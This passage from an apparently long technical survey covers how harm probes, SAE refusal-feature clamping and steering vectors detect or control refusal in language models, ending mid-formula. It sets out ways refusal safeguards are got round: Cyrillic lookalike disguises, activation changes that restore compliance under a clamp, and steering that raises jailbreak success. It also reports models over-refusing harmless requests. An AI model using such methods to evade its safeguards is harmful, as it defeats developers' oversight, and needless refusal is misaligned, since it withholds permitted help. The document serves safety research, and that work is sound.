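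Luo and colleagues attribute the improvement to MLP outputs, which they expect to reflect a request's meaning more than its wording. Their direct evidence is a plot in which these outputs cluster more tightly than the residual stream does. Weng and colleagues, by contrast, found attention outputs more useful than MLP outputs for detecting harm. Some of FGAS's accuracy may therefore come from other choices, such as the search for the best layer, number of dimensions and threshold.

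### Phrasing mistaken for harm

All these detectors depend on examples, and a probe can learn any difference between the harmful and harmless ones, even one unrelated to harm. Kwon's probe showed a mild form of this problem, giving unsafe prompts much lower scores when their phrasing was unfamiliar.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes trained to detect harmful requests can fail on unfamiliar datasets. They tested seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, training each probe on the last token's activation in the last layer, using one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was about 99% or higher on new prompts from the same datasets, but the probes caught only 0% to 43% of harmful prompts from two other datasets. Probes on larger models were no more reliable. In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe with 99.6% accuracy on familiar data caught 13%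 of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the prompts with harmless content while keeping the sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, the figure rose to 83–100%. The probes had evidently learned to associate certain ways of asking with harm. They also reacted to single words, and flagged 40–80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program).

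A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases was also right 84–100% of the time on familiar data. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harm, though the probes did not necessarily rely on the same words. However, their training data included no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so nothing in training discouraged them from relying on wording. Kramár and colleagues did include harmless security questions in training, and their selected probe flagged only 6.7% of new ones. The activations may contain a usable harm signal that a probe learns to detect only when the training examples rule out easier cues.

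More varied training data helps, but not enough to prevent a drop in performance on new datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, trained probes on all but one dataset, and tested them on the one left out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the training datasets and 0.912 when they came from a new one. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from SAE features 96.6% of the time.

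Fomin also trained a classifier on the SAE features to see which of them were shortcuts. If the classifier gives a feature the weight w after training on everything, and w(−i) after training without dataset i, then

retention = the lowest value of w(−i)/w over all the datasets

If removing one dataset cuts a feature's weight from 2.0 to 0.2, its retention is at most 0.1, so the feature is mainly useful for recognising that dataset. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples or removing the directions that identify datasets, did not close the gap.

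An AUC of 0.912 can't be compared directly with catching 0–43% of harmful requests, because the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and a deployed detector has to fix one in advance. If all the scores in a new dataset are lower, the AUC can stay high while nearly every harmful prompt falls below the threshold.

Changing the model's input can improve detection with little extra compute. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message asking the model to classify the message. They take the activation at the end of the instruction, then discard the instruction so that it cannot affect the reply. On datasets the probe was not trained on, this raised the AUC by 3.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.2 in Gemma-4-12B, but by only 0.6 in Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUC was already near the maximum.

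Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", with gains of 3.6 points in Llama and 2.7 in Gemma. In Llama, adding unrelated text made no difference. So the request to classify seems to help more than any mention of harm, although naming the real categories improved detection when false alarms had to be very rare. David and Fomin do not claim that their probe measures harmfulness.

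### A withdrawn reading

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an internal reading that failed in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. They tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts in which lookalike Cyrillic characters replaced some of the letters. With ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. With the disguised text, it refused 99% of both, so a safety test that used only harmful requests would have recorded an improvement.

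Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models still represented harm when their refusals no longer tracked it. They computed a harm direction from plain prompts and applied it to disguised versions of the same prompts, where it separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in all four models. If a model can decode the disguise, the two versions of a prompt produce similar activations, so the direction may have separated the disguised prompts only because it was computed from their plain versions.

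When the researchers excluded the test prompts from the calculation, the AUC fell to between 0.618 and 0.811, and they withdrew the result. The lowest of these values was below the 0.654 obtained from prompt length alone, which was predictive because the harmful requests were longer on average. A significance test with shuffled labels had not caught the error. The same error can affect any probe trained on plain requests and tested on the same requests in another language, cipher or format. It is still unclear whether the disguise damages the models' representation of harm or whether the models retain it without using it.

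### Whether a detector needs a causal signal

A detector needs a signal that reliably accompanies harm, but the signal doesn't have to influence the model's behaviour, because the developer's software can read it and trigger a response. A signal that strongly affects refusal can even be a poor basis for detection. Many jailbreaks succeed while lowering the refusal signal, so a detector that relied on it would tend to miss them. These jailbreaks often leave the harmfulness signal intact.

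A causal signal would not necessarily generalise better either. Models refuse some harmless questions because they contain alarming words, and a detector that perfectly tracked the cause of those refusals would make the same mistakes. Testing a detector on whole datasets left out of training, and on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, is more informative than steering or ablation.

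Causal evidence could matter more when people deliberately try to evade detection. They can shape a model's activations so that a detector misses harmful content, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting. If a model could not write a harmful answer without a particular signal, attackers could not suppress that signal without spoiling the answer. A strong signal along the harmfulness direction does not seem to be necessary in this way, since models have given harmful answers to requests disguised as code while that signal was weak.

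## When the refusal feature is held on and the model still complies

A method of control needs a signal that determines the model's reply, which a detector does not need. It also helps to know what the signal represents. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seem to offer both through their labelled features. If a feature is active when the model refuses, a developer can try to trigger refusals by clamping it, which means holding it at a high value while the model runs. Clamping such features does make models refuse more, but a model can still comply while the feature is clamped.

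### How a clamp changes an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation of h. Clamping feature i at the value c replaces h with

h′ = decode(z with zᵢ set to c) + (h − decode(z))

The last term, h − decode(z), is the reconstruction residual. Researchers add it back so that the SAE's errors don't degrade the model's text. This also means the clamp doesn't change the residual.

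The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction and adds these directions up, weighted by the feature strengths. The formula therefore simplifies to

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Clamping is a form of steering in which the size of the push varies from token to token so that the feature always ends up at c.

Suppose that activations have three numbers and that the SAE has two features. "Refusal" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and "public transport" has the direction (0, 1, 0). The encoder takes their strengths from the first two numbers. For the activation (1, 4, 2), the strengths are 1 and 4, the decoder returns (1, 4, 0), and the residual is (0, 0, 2). Clamping refusal at 3 gives

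h′ = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 0, 2) = (3, 4, 2)

Now suppose later layers cause a refusal when the first and third numbers add up to more than 4. Their sum was 3 before the clamp and is 5 after it, so the model refuses. But if something lowers the third number by 2, the activation becomes (3, 4, 0), the sum returns to 3, and the model complies. The SAE still gives refusal a strength of 3, because the change was entirely in the part it fails to reproduce.

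### What clamping achieves and costs

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) used a single harmful request to find a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 100 of the sparse autoencoder's 24,576 features were active on at least two tokens of the model's refusal. The researchers held each of these candidates at a fixed value on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently. The table shows the effect of holding it at 10 or 12. The prompts come from the test set released with WildGuard, and the jailbreaks are multi-turn conversations that lead up to a harmful request.

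| Measure | No clamp | Held at 10 | Held at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Multi-turn jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

We would expect the model to refuse more harmless requests, since the clamp holds the feature on whatever the user asks. The fall in knowledge and mathematics scores is harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the answers to these tests, so the model was getting more questions wrong. It also began to strongly favour answer C on the multiple-choice questions. Clamping a feature for philosophy could lower the scores even more, so the damage seems to come from forcing a feature to a high value rather than from anything specific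 to refusal.

A system prompt that told the model to consider safety compared well with the clamp in some respects. It cut successful multi-turn jailbreaks to 29.4% and left the MMLU score at 68.0%. It was less effective on unsafe WildGuard requests, where the model refused 69.5%.

Gentler clamping does less harm to the model's general performance. When the researchers held two refusal features at 4, the success rate of jailbreaks using optimised strings fell from 53.8% to 13.0%, while the MMLU score fell by only 3 points and the mathematics score rose slightly. But they had optimised the strings against the unclamped model, and strings optimised against the clamped model might succeed more often.

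Other models show a similar trade-off. In Llama-3.1-8B, O'Brien and colleagues raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard requests from 59.8% to 80.0%, but the mathematics score fell from 78.9% to 60.7%. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports steering Qwen3-4B by adding a fixed multiple of one refusal feature's direction. Refusals of unsafe XSTest requests rose from 68.5% to 95.0%, but refusals of harmless ones also rose, from 3.2% to 51.6%. Both changes were smaller in Qwen3-1.7B.

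### What a refusal feature stands for

A feature can switch refusals on and off without representing the decision to refuse. In Qwen3-1.7B, Kazei broke the refusal direction down into SAE features and found that most of them concerned the style of a refusal. Only one produced the opening word, and the causal effect came from that word. Clamping such a feature could produce refusals just by making the reply open like one.

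Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B that affected refusal when turned down. They tested seven kinds of harm and found seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama that mattered for every kind, while others mattered only for some. Turning down the common features overcame refusals much more often than turning down the specific ones, so the researchers interpreted the common features as closest to refusal itself and the specific ones as representing harm.

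Turning down the harm features also weakened the refusal features, by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Turning down much larger sets of random features weakened them by 5% and 19% respectively. This supports the idea that a representation of harm feeds into refusal. It also means that a clamp on the refusal features acts after the model has recognised harm.

### Compliance returns with the clamp on

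In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) tested whether clamping features eliminates a behaviour or only blocks one route to it. They took a behaviour that the clamp suppresses, kept the clamp on, and looked for a small additional change to the activations that brings the behaviour back. The change must leave the clamped features close to their set values, since otherwise it might just undo the clamp. If such a change exists, the clamped features affect the behaviour but don't fully control it.

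Cui and colleagues also tried to restore compliance in a model made to refuse. They clamped a set of refusal features across several layers of Gemma-2B while it replied to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, and the clamped model refused 203 of them. They counted only 24 of these cases as valid, those in which the ordinary model had answered without any sign of refusal or warning. With the additional change, the model stopped refusing in 23 of the 24 cases, or 95.8%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 79.8% to 99.3%.

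The researchers measured how far the clamped features had moved by

drift = length of (z after the change − z under the clamp) / length of (z under the clamp)

where z here includes only the clamped features. The average drift was 0.131. For a single feature held at 3, that would be a movement of about 0.4. Nearly all the movement was downward, towards less refusal, so the change may have been partly undoing the clamp.

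To check this, Cui and colleagues split each successful change into parts and applied each part separately. The table gives the results for the 24 requests.

| Part of the change applied | No longer refused | Close to the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole change | 23 | 15 |
| Reconstruction residual only | 23 | 14 |
| SAE features without a clamp only | 2 | 1 |
| Clamped refusal features only | 0 | 0 |

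The small change in the clamped features never restored compliance on its own, while the change in the residual restored it almost as well as the whole change did. The residual can therefore affect whether the model refuses, and a clamp that passes it through unchanged does not block that effect.

It is less clear that the model normally uses the residual for this purpose. An SAE keeps most of its features at zero for any given activation, and a small change in an arbitrary direction usually activates few new ones, so most of the change would count as residual by definition. The table shows where an effective change ended up, which may not be where the model stores information about whether to comply.

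The 95.8% also overstates how well the original behaviour returned, because it counts every reply that doesn't open with a refusal or safety phrase, including garbled ones. Only 15 of the 24 replies were close to what the ordinary model had written. When a program sorted the replies by their openings, 19 looked like answers, 4 like partial refusals, and 1 like a full refusal or nonsense. On requests from HarmBench, the model stopped refusing in all 43 valid cases, but only 19 replies were close to the ordinary model's. The change added in those cases averaged only about 5% of the activation's length.

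Clamping more features did not solve the problem. With 5 to 20 features clamped in one layer, Cui and colleagues could still stop 93% to 100% of refusals. With 61 features clamped, they stopped all 64 refusals, but only 8 replies resembled the original answers. They attribute this low resemblance to the broad clamp damaging the model's output in general.

Three other tasks gave similar results:

- **Recognising categories of text.** Removing SAE features had stopped a probe from detecting a category, such as a profession in a biography. An added change restored detection in 74.9% of cases, with almost no return of the removed features.
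- **Suppressing knowledge of biology.** A clamp had made a model give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that it had previously answered correctly. An added change restored 90 of 91 correct answers, with no measurable drift in the clamped features.
- **Choosing between two names.** A clamp had made GPT-2 Small, an early language model, complete sentences with the wrong person's name. An added change restored the right name in all 37 cases.

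### A route that exists and a route the model takes

An obvious objection is that users can't make these changes. They can only write text, and the activations that text produces may never resemble the ones Cui and colleagues constructed. A researcher with enough freedom to alter a model's activations can probably get it to do many things that no prompt would. The experiment may have created a new route around the refusal feature instead of finding one that already existed. Cui and colleagues describe the test as a diagnostic that needs access to the model's internals, and say it is not a usable jailbreak. Anyone with that access could also switch off the clamp that holds the refusal feature on.

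The researchers also tried adding optimised vectors to the end of the prompt, which is closer to what a user can do, although the vectors don't correspond to real words. These vectors restored compliance too, but they moved the clamped features much further. So far, the researchers have restored compliance while leaving the features nearly unchanged only by changing activations inside the network.

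Ordinary jailbreaks often work by weakening the refusal features, which clamping the features on would prevent. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests reworded to look innocent with plain versions of the same requests. The refusal features were 73% weaker in Gemma and 40% weaker in Llama when the rewording succeeded, but only 18% and 10% weaker when it failed.

Yet text alone can sometimes make a model comply while its refusal feature is clamped. With the feature in Phi-3 Mini held at 12, almost a third of the multi-turn jailbreaks still succeeded. No one had altered any other activation in those conversations, so the model could comply without this feature being turned down, which means the feature isn't a complete bottleneck. Chua and colleagues similarly found that rewritten requests could succeed while the refusal signal stayed strong. These results don't settle whether text could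 also defeat the larger set of features in Gemma-2B, where the evidence still comes from changing internal activations.

### Refusal features that wait in reserve

Models may also have backup routes to refusal that they start using without any added vector. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (AAAI 2026), Prakash, Yeo and colleagues looked for sets of SAE features whose removal made Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Using 861 requests, they found 2,538 such features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Removing them produced harmful answers to 33% of the requests in Gemma and 70% in Llama.

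In Llama, 77 of these 110 features had a strength of zero on the requests for which they supposedly mattered, as did 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma. Setting such a feature to zero should have no effect. But when the researchers left the inactive features alone and removed only the active ones, the number of harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that removing the active features allowed the inactive ones to switch on and keep the refusal going.

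This partly answers the objection to Cui and colleagues' test, because here the researchers only removed features and the network itself activated the replacements. It also shows why an SAE feature can matter even if it is inactive in ordinary use. However, the replacements preserved refusal when the researchers tried to remove it, whereas Cui and colleagues restored compliance while a clamp was enforcing refusal. A model with many backup routes to refusal could be hard to jailbreak and still have other routes to compliance.

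Where the dormant features in Llama became active also raises doubt about what they do. After the removal, 74% of them became active on chat-template tokens, nearly all of them on the marker that opens the text. A transformer computes the activation at the opening marker from that marker alone, so a feature that switches on there can't be responding to the harmful request. It may be reacting to the disturbance caused by removing other features. Yeo and colleagues excluded this token from their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and uninformative.

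Features with no connection to the request could still affect refusal, because later tokens can draw on the opening marker through attention. Prakash and colleagues tested this by clamping the dormant features to positive values on that token while asking harmless questions. Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful, and at higher values it called meditation illegal and refused to answer. Llama only produced broken sentences containing the word "no". The evidence that the dormant features promote refusal is therefore stronger for Gemma than for Llama, and the features' activity was also less concentrated on the opening marker in Gemma.

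### Whether SAE features are real units

Clamping a feature relies on the SAE having picked out a unit that the model uses. The feature labels are limited evidence that it has. When Prakash and colleagues asked people to match features with kinds of harm, using the features' descriptions and the texts that activated them most, their choices agreed with the features' activity only 13.4% of the time. Many of the features whose removal stopped refusals had labels about programming or punctuation. Prakash and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that SAEs trained from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features.

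A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations. Each activation was built from a few of 3,200 random directions, which served as the true features, and some directions appeared much more often than others. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the common ones, and the best recovered 43%.

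They then trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with versions that had little freedom to learn. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. This version scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs on how easily features could be labelled (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well single features identified concepts (0.69 against 0.72). It did about as well when features were used to change one fact without changing others (0.73 against 0.72).

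These directions were less random than the comparison suggests. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have one of 0.6 with an entirely different direction, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the directions could not move at all, the score for changing facts dropped to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself.

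The selected features clearly have something to do with refusal, because removing random active features instead produced no harmful answers in Llama and only five in Gemma. Doubts about the SAE features still limit what a developer can infer from a successful clamp. A feature labelled "refusal" may be one fragment of a larger mechanism, and a list of refusal features may omit others that the SAE never learned.

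Better SAEs might recover some of what is missing. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that the residual left by widely used SAEs for Gemma-2-9B still contained a good deal of linear structure that an SAE could in principle represent. SAEs trained only on clinical text captured more of this structure in that domain. But a smaller residual may not improve control. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and found almost no relationship between how well they reconstructed activations and how reliably their features' effects predicted behaviour when the features were combined.

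### Readable signals without control outside refusal

The gap between reading a signal and controlling behaviour also appears in medical triage, where a model has to recognise which patients need urgent help. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. The model flagged 65 hazards and missed 79, although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. Clamping the 20 SAE features most closely associated with hazards corrected none of the 79 misses. The best of the other methods they tried on this model, steering along a direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones, corrected 19 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had flagged.

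The clamp's failure is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only about 63,000 token activations from the same 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active at each token, which is far from sparse. Clamping random features changed no outcomes either, so the intervention may have been too weak.

The gap between the probe and the replies is also smaller than it looks. On a more careful reading of the replies, the model had flagged 73% of the hazards rather than 45%. The probe also had an easier task, because physicians had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only who had written each case would have reached an AUC of 0.83.

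Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied financial decisions, where people tend to take different risks depending on whether an earlier gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled. In Gemma 3 4B, a difference-in-means direction from 756 pairs of prompts separated the two situations, including in new prompts written by another model. The researchers then steered the model along this direction on 648 prompts that asked it to choose a bet of up to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk. The median change in both choices was zero at every strength they tried. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs whichever way they steered, so the direction gave no consistent control.

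Steering also had little effect when Walsh and Barkett asked Gemma directly whether a gain or loss was settled. It answered "realized" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% with strong steering towards that answer, and 12.0% with equally strong steering away from it. This check used a slightly different direction, and some prompts contained the instructions twice. Walsh and Barkett changed only the last token's activation in one layer, so Gemma may still use the distinction in other tokens or layers when choosing bets.

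## What steering does to jailbreak resistance

Steering can weaken or strengthen a model's refusal signal without retraining. Weakening it should make the model answer harmless questions that it wrongly refuses, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while strengthening it should make the model safer. But refusals of harmful and harmless requests tend to rise and fall together, and many jailbreaks already work by weakening the refusal signal, so a steered model may respond to jailbreaks quite differently from the original.

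### Turning refusal down

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal. They wanted to know whether steering changes only what the developer meant to change, a property they call specificity, and they divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity** means that the model still writes fluently and does as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics.
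- **Control specificity** means that closely related behaviour survives. Here, the model should still respond safely to plainly harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour also survives under unusual conditions, here when jailbreak text precedes the harmful request.

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, none had tested robust specificity.

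They compared five ways of finding a steering vector. One is difference-in-means, and another uses the weights of a linear probe. A third, the supervised steering vector, is trained so that adding it makes the desired replies more likely. Rank-1 representation fine-tuning combines that training objective with a probe. Partial orthogonalisation starts with one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal. It removes some of what the over-refusal direction shares with the other, then ablates what remains of the over-refusal direction.

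Most of the methods came in two versions. The unconstrained version was trained only on harmless requests, with answers as good examples and refusals as bad ones. The constrained version also included refusals of harmful requests as good examples, so that the vector would preserve them. Partial orthogonalisation has such a constraint built in.

The table gives the results of the constrained versions, with ranges covering the five methods. Llama Guard 2 classified replies as safe or unsafe. For the jailbreak test, Goyal and Daumé combined 100 harmful requests with 25 jailbreak texts.

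| Model | Safe replies to plain harmful requests: unsteered, then change in points | Safe replies under jailbreaks, unsteered | Fall under jailbreaks, in points | Relative fall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97%, −10 to +1 | 55% | 19–30 | 35–55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88%, −3 to +5 | 60% | 5–18 | 20–30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95%, −8 to +1 | 92% | 8–15 | 8–16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92%, +4 | 60% | 10–16 | 17–27% |

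The percentages in the last column are relative changes, not percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the linear probe cut safe replies under jailbreaks from 55% to 25%, a fall of 30 points, or 55% of the original figure. The reported range for Qwen leaves out the supervised vector, which lowered the safe-reply rate by only 5 points. That small drop is not a reason to prefer the vector, because it also cut Qwen's accuracy on MMLU from 62% to 33% and made its text much less fluent.

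Otherwise, steering performed well on the usual tests. Every method made all four models answer more of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests that resembled the training examples, by 4 to 32 points. Steering mostly preserved fluency and benchmark scores. Safety on plain harmful requests fell significantly, by 7 to 10 points, in only four of the 20 combinations of model and method.

The constraint made little difference. Without it, Llama-3.1-8B lost 27 to 32 points under jailbreaks and Qwen lost 15 to 22, about the same as with it. It clearly helped only the supervised vector, which also reduced over-refusal less with the constraint in those two models. Methods that reduced over-refusal more tended to weaken jailbreak resistance more. In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe produced the largest gain on harmless requests (10 points) and the largest loss under jailbreaks, while the supervised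 vector produced the smallest of each. The pattern was similar in Qwen and Gemma but weaker in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Why plain requests hide the damage

Suppose that a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 4. A plain harmful request produces a signal of 10, the same request inside a jailbreak produces 5, and a harmless request that sounds dangerous produces 4.5. The model refuses all three. Now a developer steers the signal down by 1.5:

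| Request | Before | After | Result after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 10 | 8.5 | Still refused |
| Harmful, in a jailbreak | 5 | 3.5 | Answered |
| Harmless but alarming | 4.5 | 3 | Answered |

The steering stops the over-refusal but also lets the jailbreak through. A push of 0.7 would have stopped the over-refusal and still blocked the jailbreak. A test that uses only plain harmful requests would not show this difference, because those requests start so far above the threshold that the model refuses them at both strengths.

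The way developers choose a steering strength can make this worse. Goyal and Daumé picked the strength that maximised compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones, using plain requests for both. This selects for vectors that do well on plain harmful requests, which partly explains the good results on those requests. It doesn't select for vectors that preserve resistance to jailbreaks.

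Goyal and Daumé also plotted activations from layer 20 of Qwen along the two axes of greatest variation. Adding a jailbreak prefix moved harmful requests towards the harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests in that region may also make it more willing to answer jailbroken ones. But the plot covers only two of several thousand axes, and a detector that uses the others might still tell jailbroken requests from harmless ones.

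### Steering for a different purpose

A developer may weaken refusal without trying to. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two vectors made entirely from harmless instructions on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. One was meant to make the models more compliant, and the other to make them reply in JSON. The JSON vector was the average difference between activations for requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, and it raised the share of valid JSON replies by 6 to 13 percentage points.

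The compliance vector is the less surprising case, because steering with it is close to subtracting a refusal direction. To make it, the researchers paired harmless instructions with opening words that refuse or comply, then found the main axis separating the two. Steering Llama-3-8B along this axis, away from refusal, raised the attack success rate on 400 plain HarmBench requests from 2% to 38.5%.

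Goyal and Daumé saw no such collapse on plain requests, probably because they chose their steering strengths to avoid it. Xiong and colleagues instead tuned the compliance vector for good answers to harmless prompts and few refusals, and added it in nine layers.

The JSON vector has no obvious connection with refusal, yet it raised attack success on plain requests in Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. With an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting the request, success rose from 77% without steering to 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. JSON steering also raised the success of two other automated jailbreaks by 4 and 6 percentage points, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the differences are just two and three requests.

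The size of the JSON effect also depends on which judge scores the responses. On a separate set of plain harmful requests, JSON steering lowered refusals by 2 to 15 percentage points across the three models according to one judge, and by 3 to 5 according to another. The two judges' refusal rates for unsteered Llama-3-8B were 25% and 86%. Refusals fell in every model under both judges, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

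Xiong and colleagues then added safety examples when computing the compliance vector. They used 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant openings and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. In Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate on plain requests was 5% with the mixed vector and 36% with the ordinary compliance vector in the same test. Under the rewriting attack, it was 76% with the mixed vector, 93% with the ordinary one and 73% without steering.

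This looks better than the result of Goyal and Daumé's constraint, but how much benefit the mixed vector kept is unclear. Llama-3-8B refused only 2 of 100 harmless prompts without steering and 1 with the mixed vector, so a vector that did almost nothing could have given the same results.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a property that predicts which vectors are dangerous. They audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. They computed each vector from the average difference between activations for multiple-choice answers that express the trait and answers that don't.

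Steering raised attack success by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait and its strength. Changes were typically below 15 points on plain harmful requests and much larger when the prompt also contained a simple jailbreak. A trait's effect was hard to predict from its name. Sycophancy generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might guess, but coordination with other AIs made them harder.

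The vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast attack success changed with steering strength:

slope = (attack success at strength 1.5 − attack success at strength −1.5) / 3

They then fitted a line relating this slope to the cosine similarity. In five of the six models, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made jailbreaks more successful. The exception was the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a correlation of 0.15. In Qwen2.5-32B, the fitted line falls by 193 points per unit of cosine similarity, so changing a vector's similarity with refusal from 0 to −0.1 would add about 19 points of attack success for each unit of steering strength. These figures are for the jailbreak that showed the clearest effect, so the relationship may be less neat for jailbreaks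 in general.

The overlap also affected harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector that pointed away from refusal reduced over-refusal, and one that pointed towards refusal sharply increased it.

If the overlap causes the harm, removing it should make a vector safe. Li and colleagues took the component along the refusal direction r out of each steering vector v before adding it to the model:

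v′ = v − (r·v)r

This is the ablation formula applied to the vector instead of the activation, so it leaves the model's own refusal signal intact. It reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% in Qwen2.5-3B and 15–25% in the other five models. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the average change under one jailbreak fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The average includes vectors that had made the model safer, so these percentages measure how much of steering's effect disappeared, whether steering had raised or lowered attack success.

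A vector's similarity to the refusal direction can therefore predict most of the variation in harm while causing only a small part of it. Li and colleagues offer two explanations. Refusal may depend on several directions, and a vector that opposes one may tend to oppose the others. Later layers may also turn what remains of the vector back into a push against refusal.

### A better direction to remove

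Li and Kasneci (2026), two members of the same team, later looked for the harmful component without assuming that it lay along the refusal direction. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, they used gradient descent to find a direction whose removal from a steering vector made the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. The edited vector also had to keep its intended effect without making the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

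The vectors tested were for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table gives the average attack success rate across these traits and seven settings, one with plain requests and six with jailbreaks.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
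| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the ordinary refusal direction again recovered only part of the loss, from about an eighth in Qwen2.5-7B to just under half in Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the learned direction recovered nearly all of the loss or more than all of it. This also held for three kinds of jailbreak not used in the search. The edited vectors had 88–113% of their original effect on the intended trait, depending on the model, and refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests rose by at most about 3 points over the unsteered model.

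Both constraints mattered. In a test on Llama, removing both from the search slightly lowered attack success, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the steering no longer produced the intended trait.

It's less certain that the learned direction is just the harmful part of the vector. Removing a harmful part should at best restore the model's original resistance to jailbreaks, but in Qwen2.5-7B the edited vectors usually made jailbreaks less successful than with no steering. They did so whether Li and Kasneci added or subtracted them, so a hidden component that promotes refusal can't fully explain the result either. The search favoured any increase in refusal within the constraints, and it may have found vectors that interfere with jailbreaks in some other way.

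### Turning refusal up

Adding a refusal direction should widen the gap that a jailbreak has to close. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, made the change permanent by editing the weights, a method they call rank-one safety injection. They found a direction s by difference-in-means from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. Then they changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

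W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

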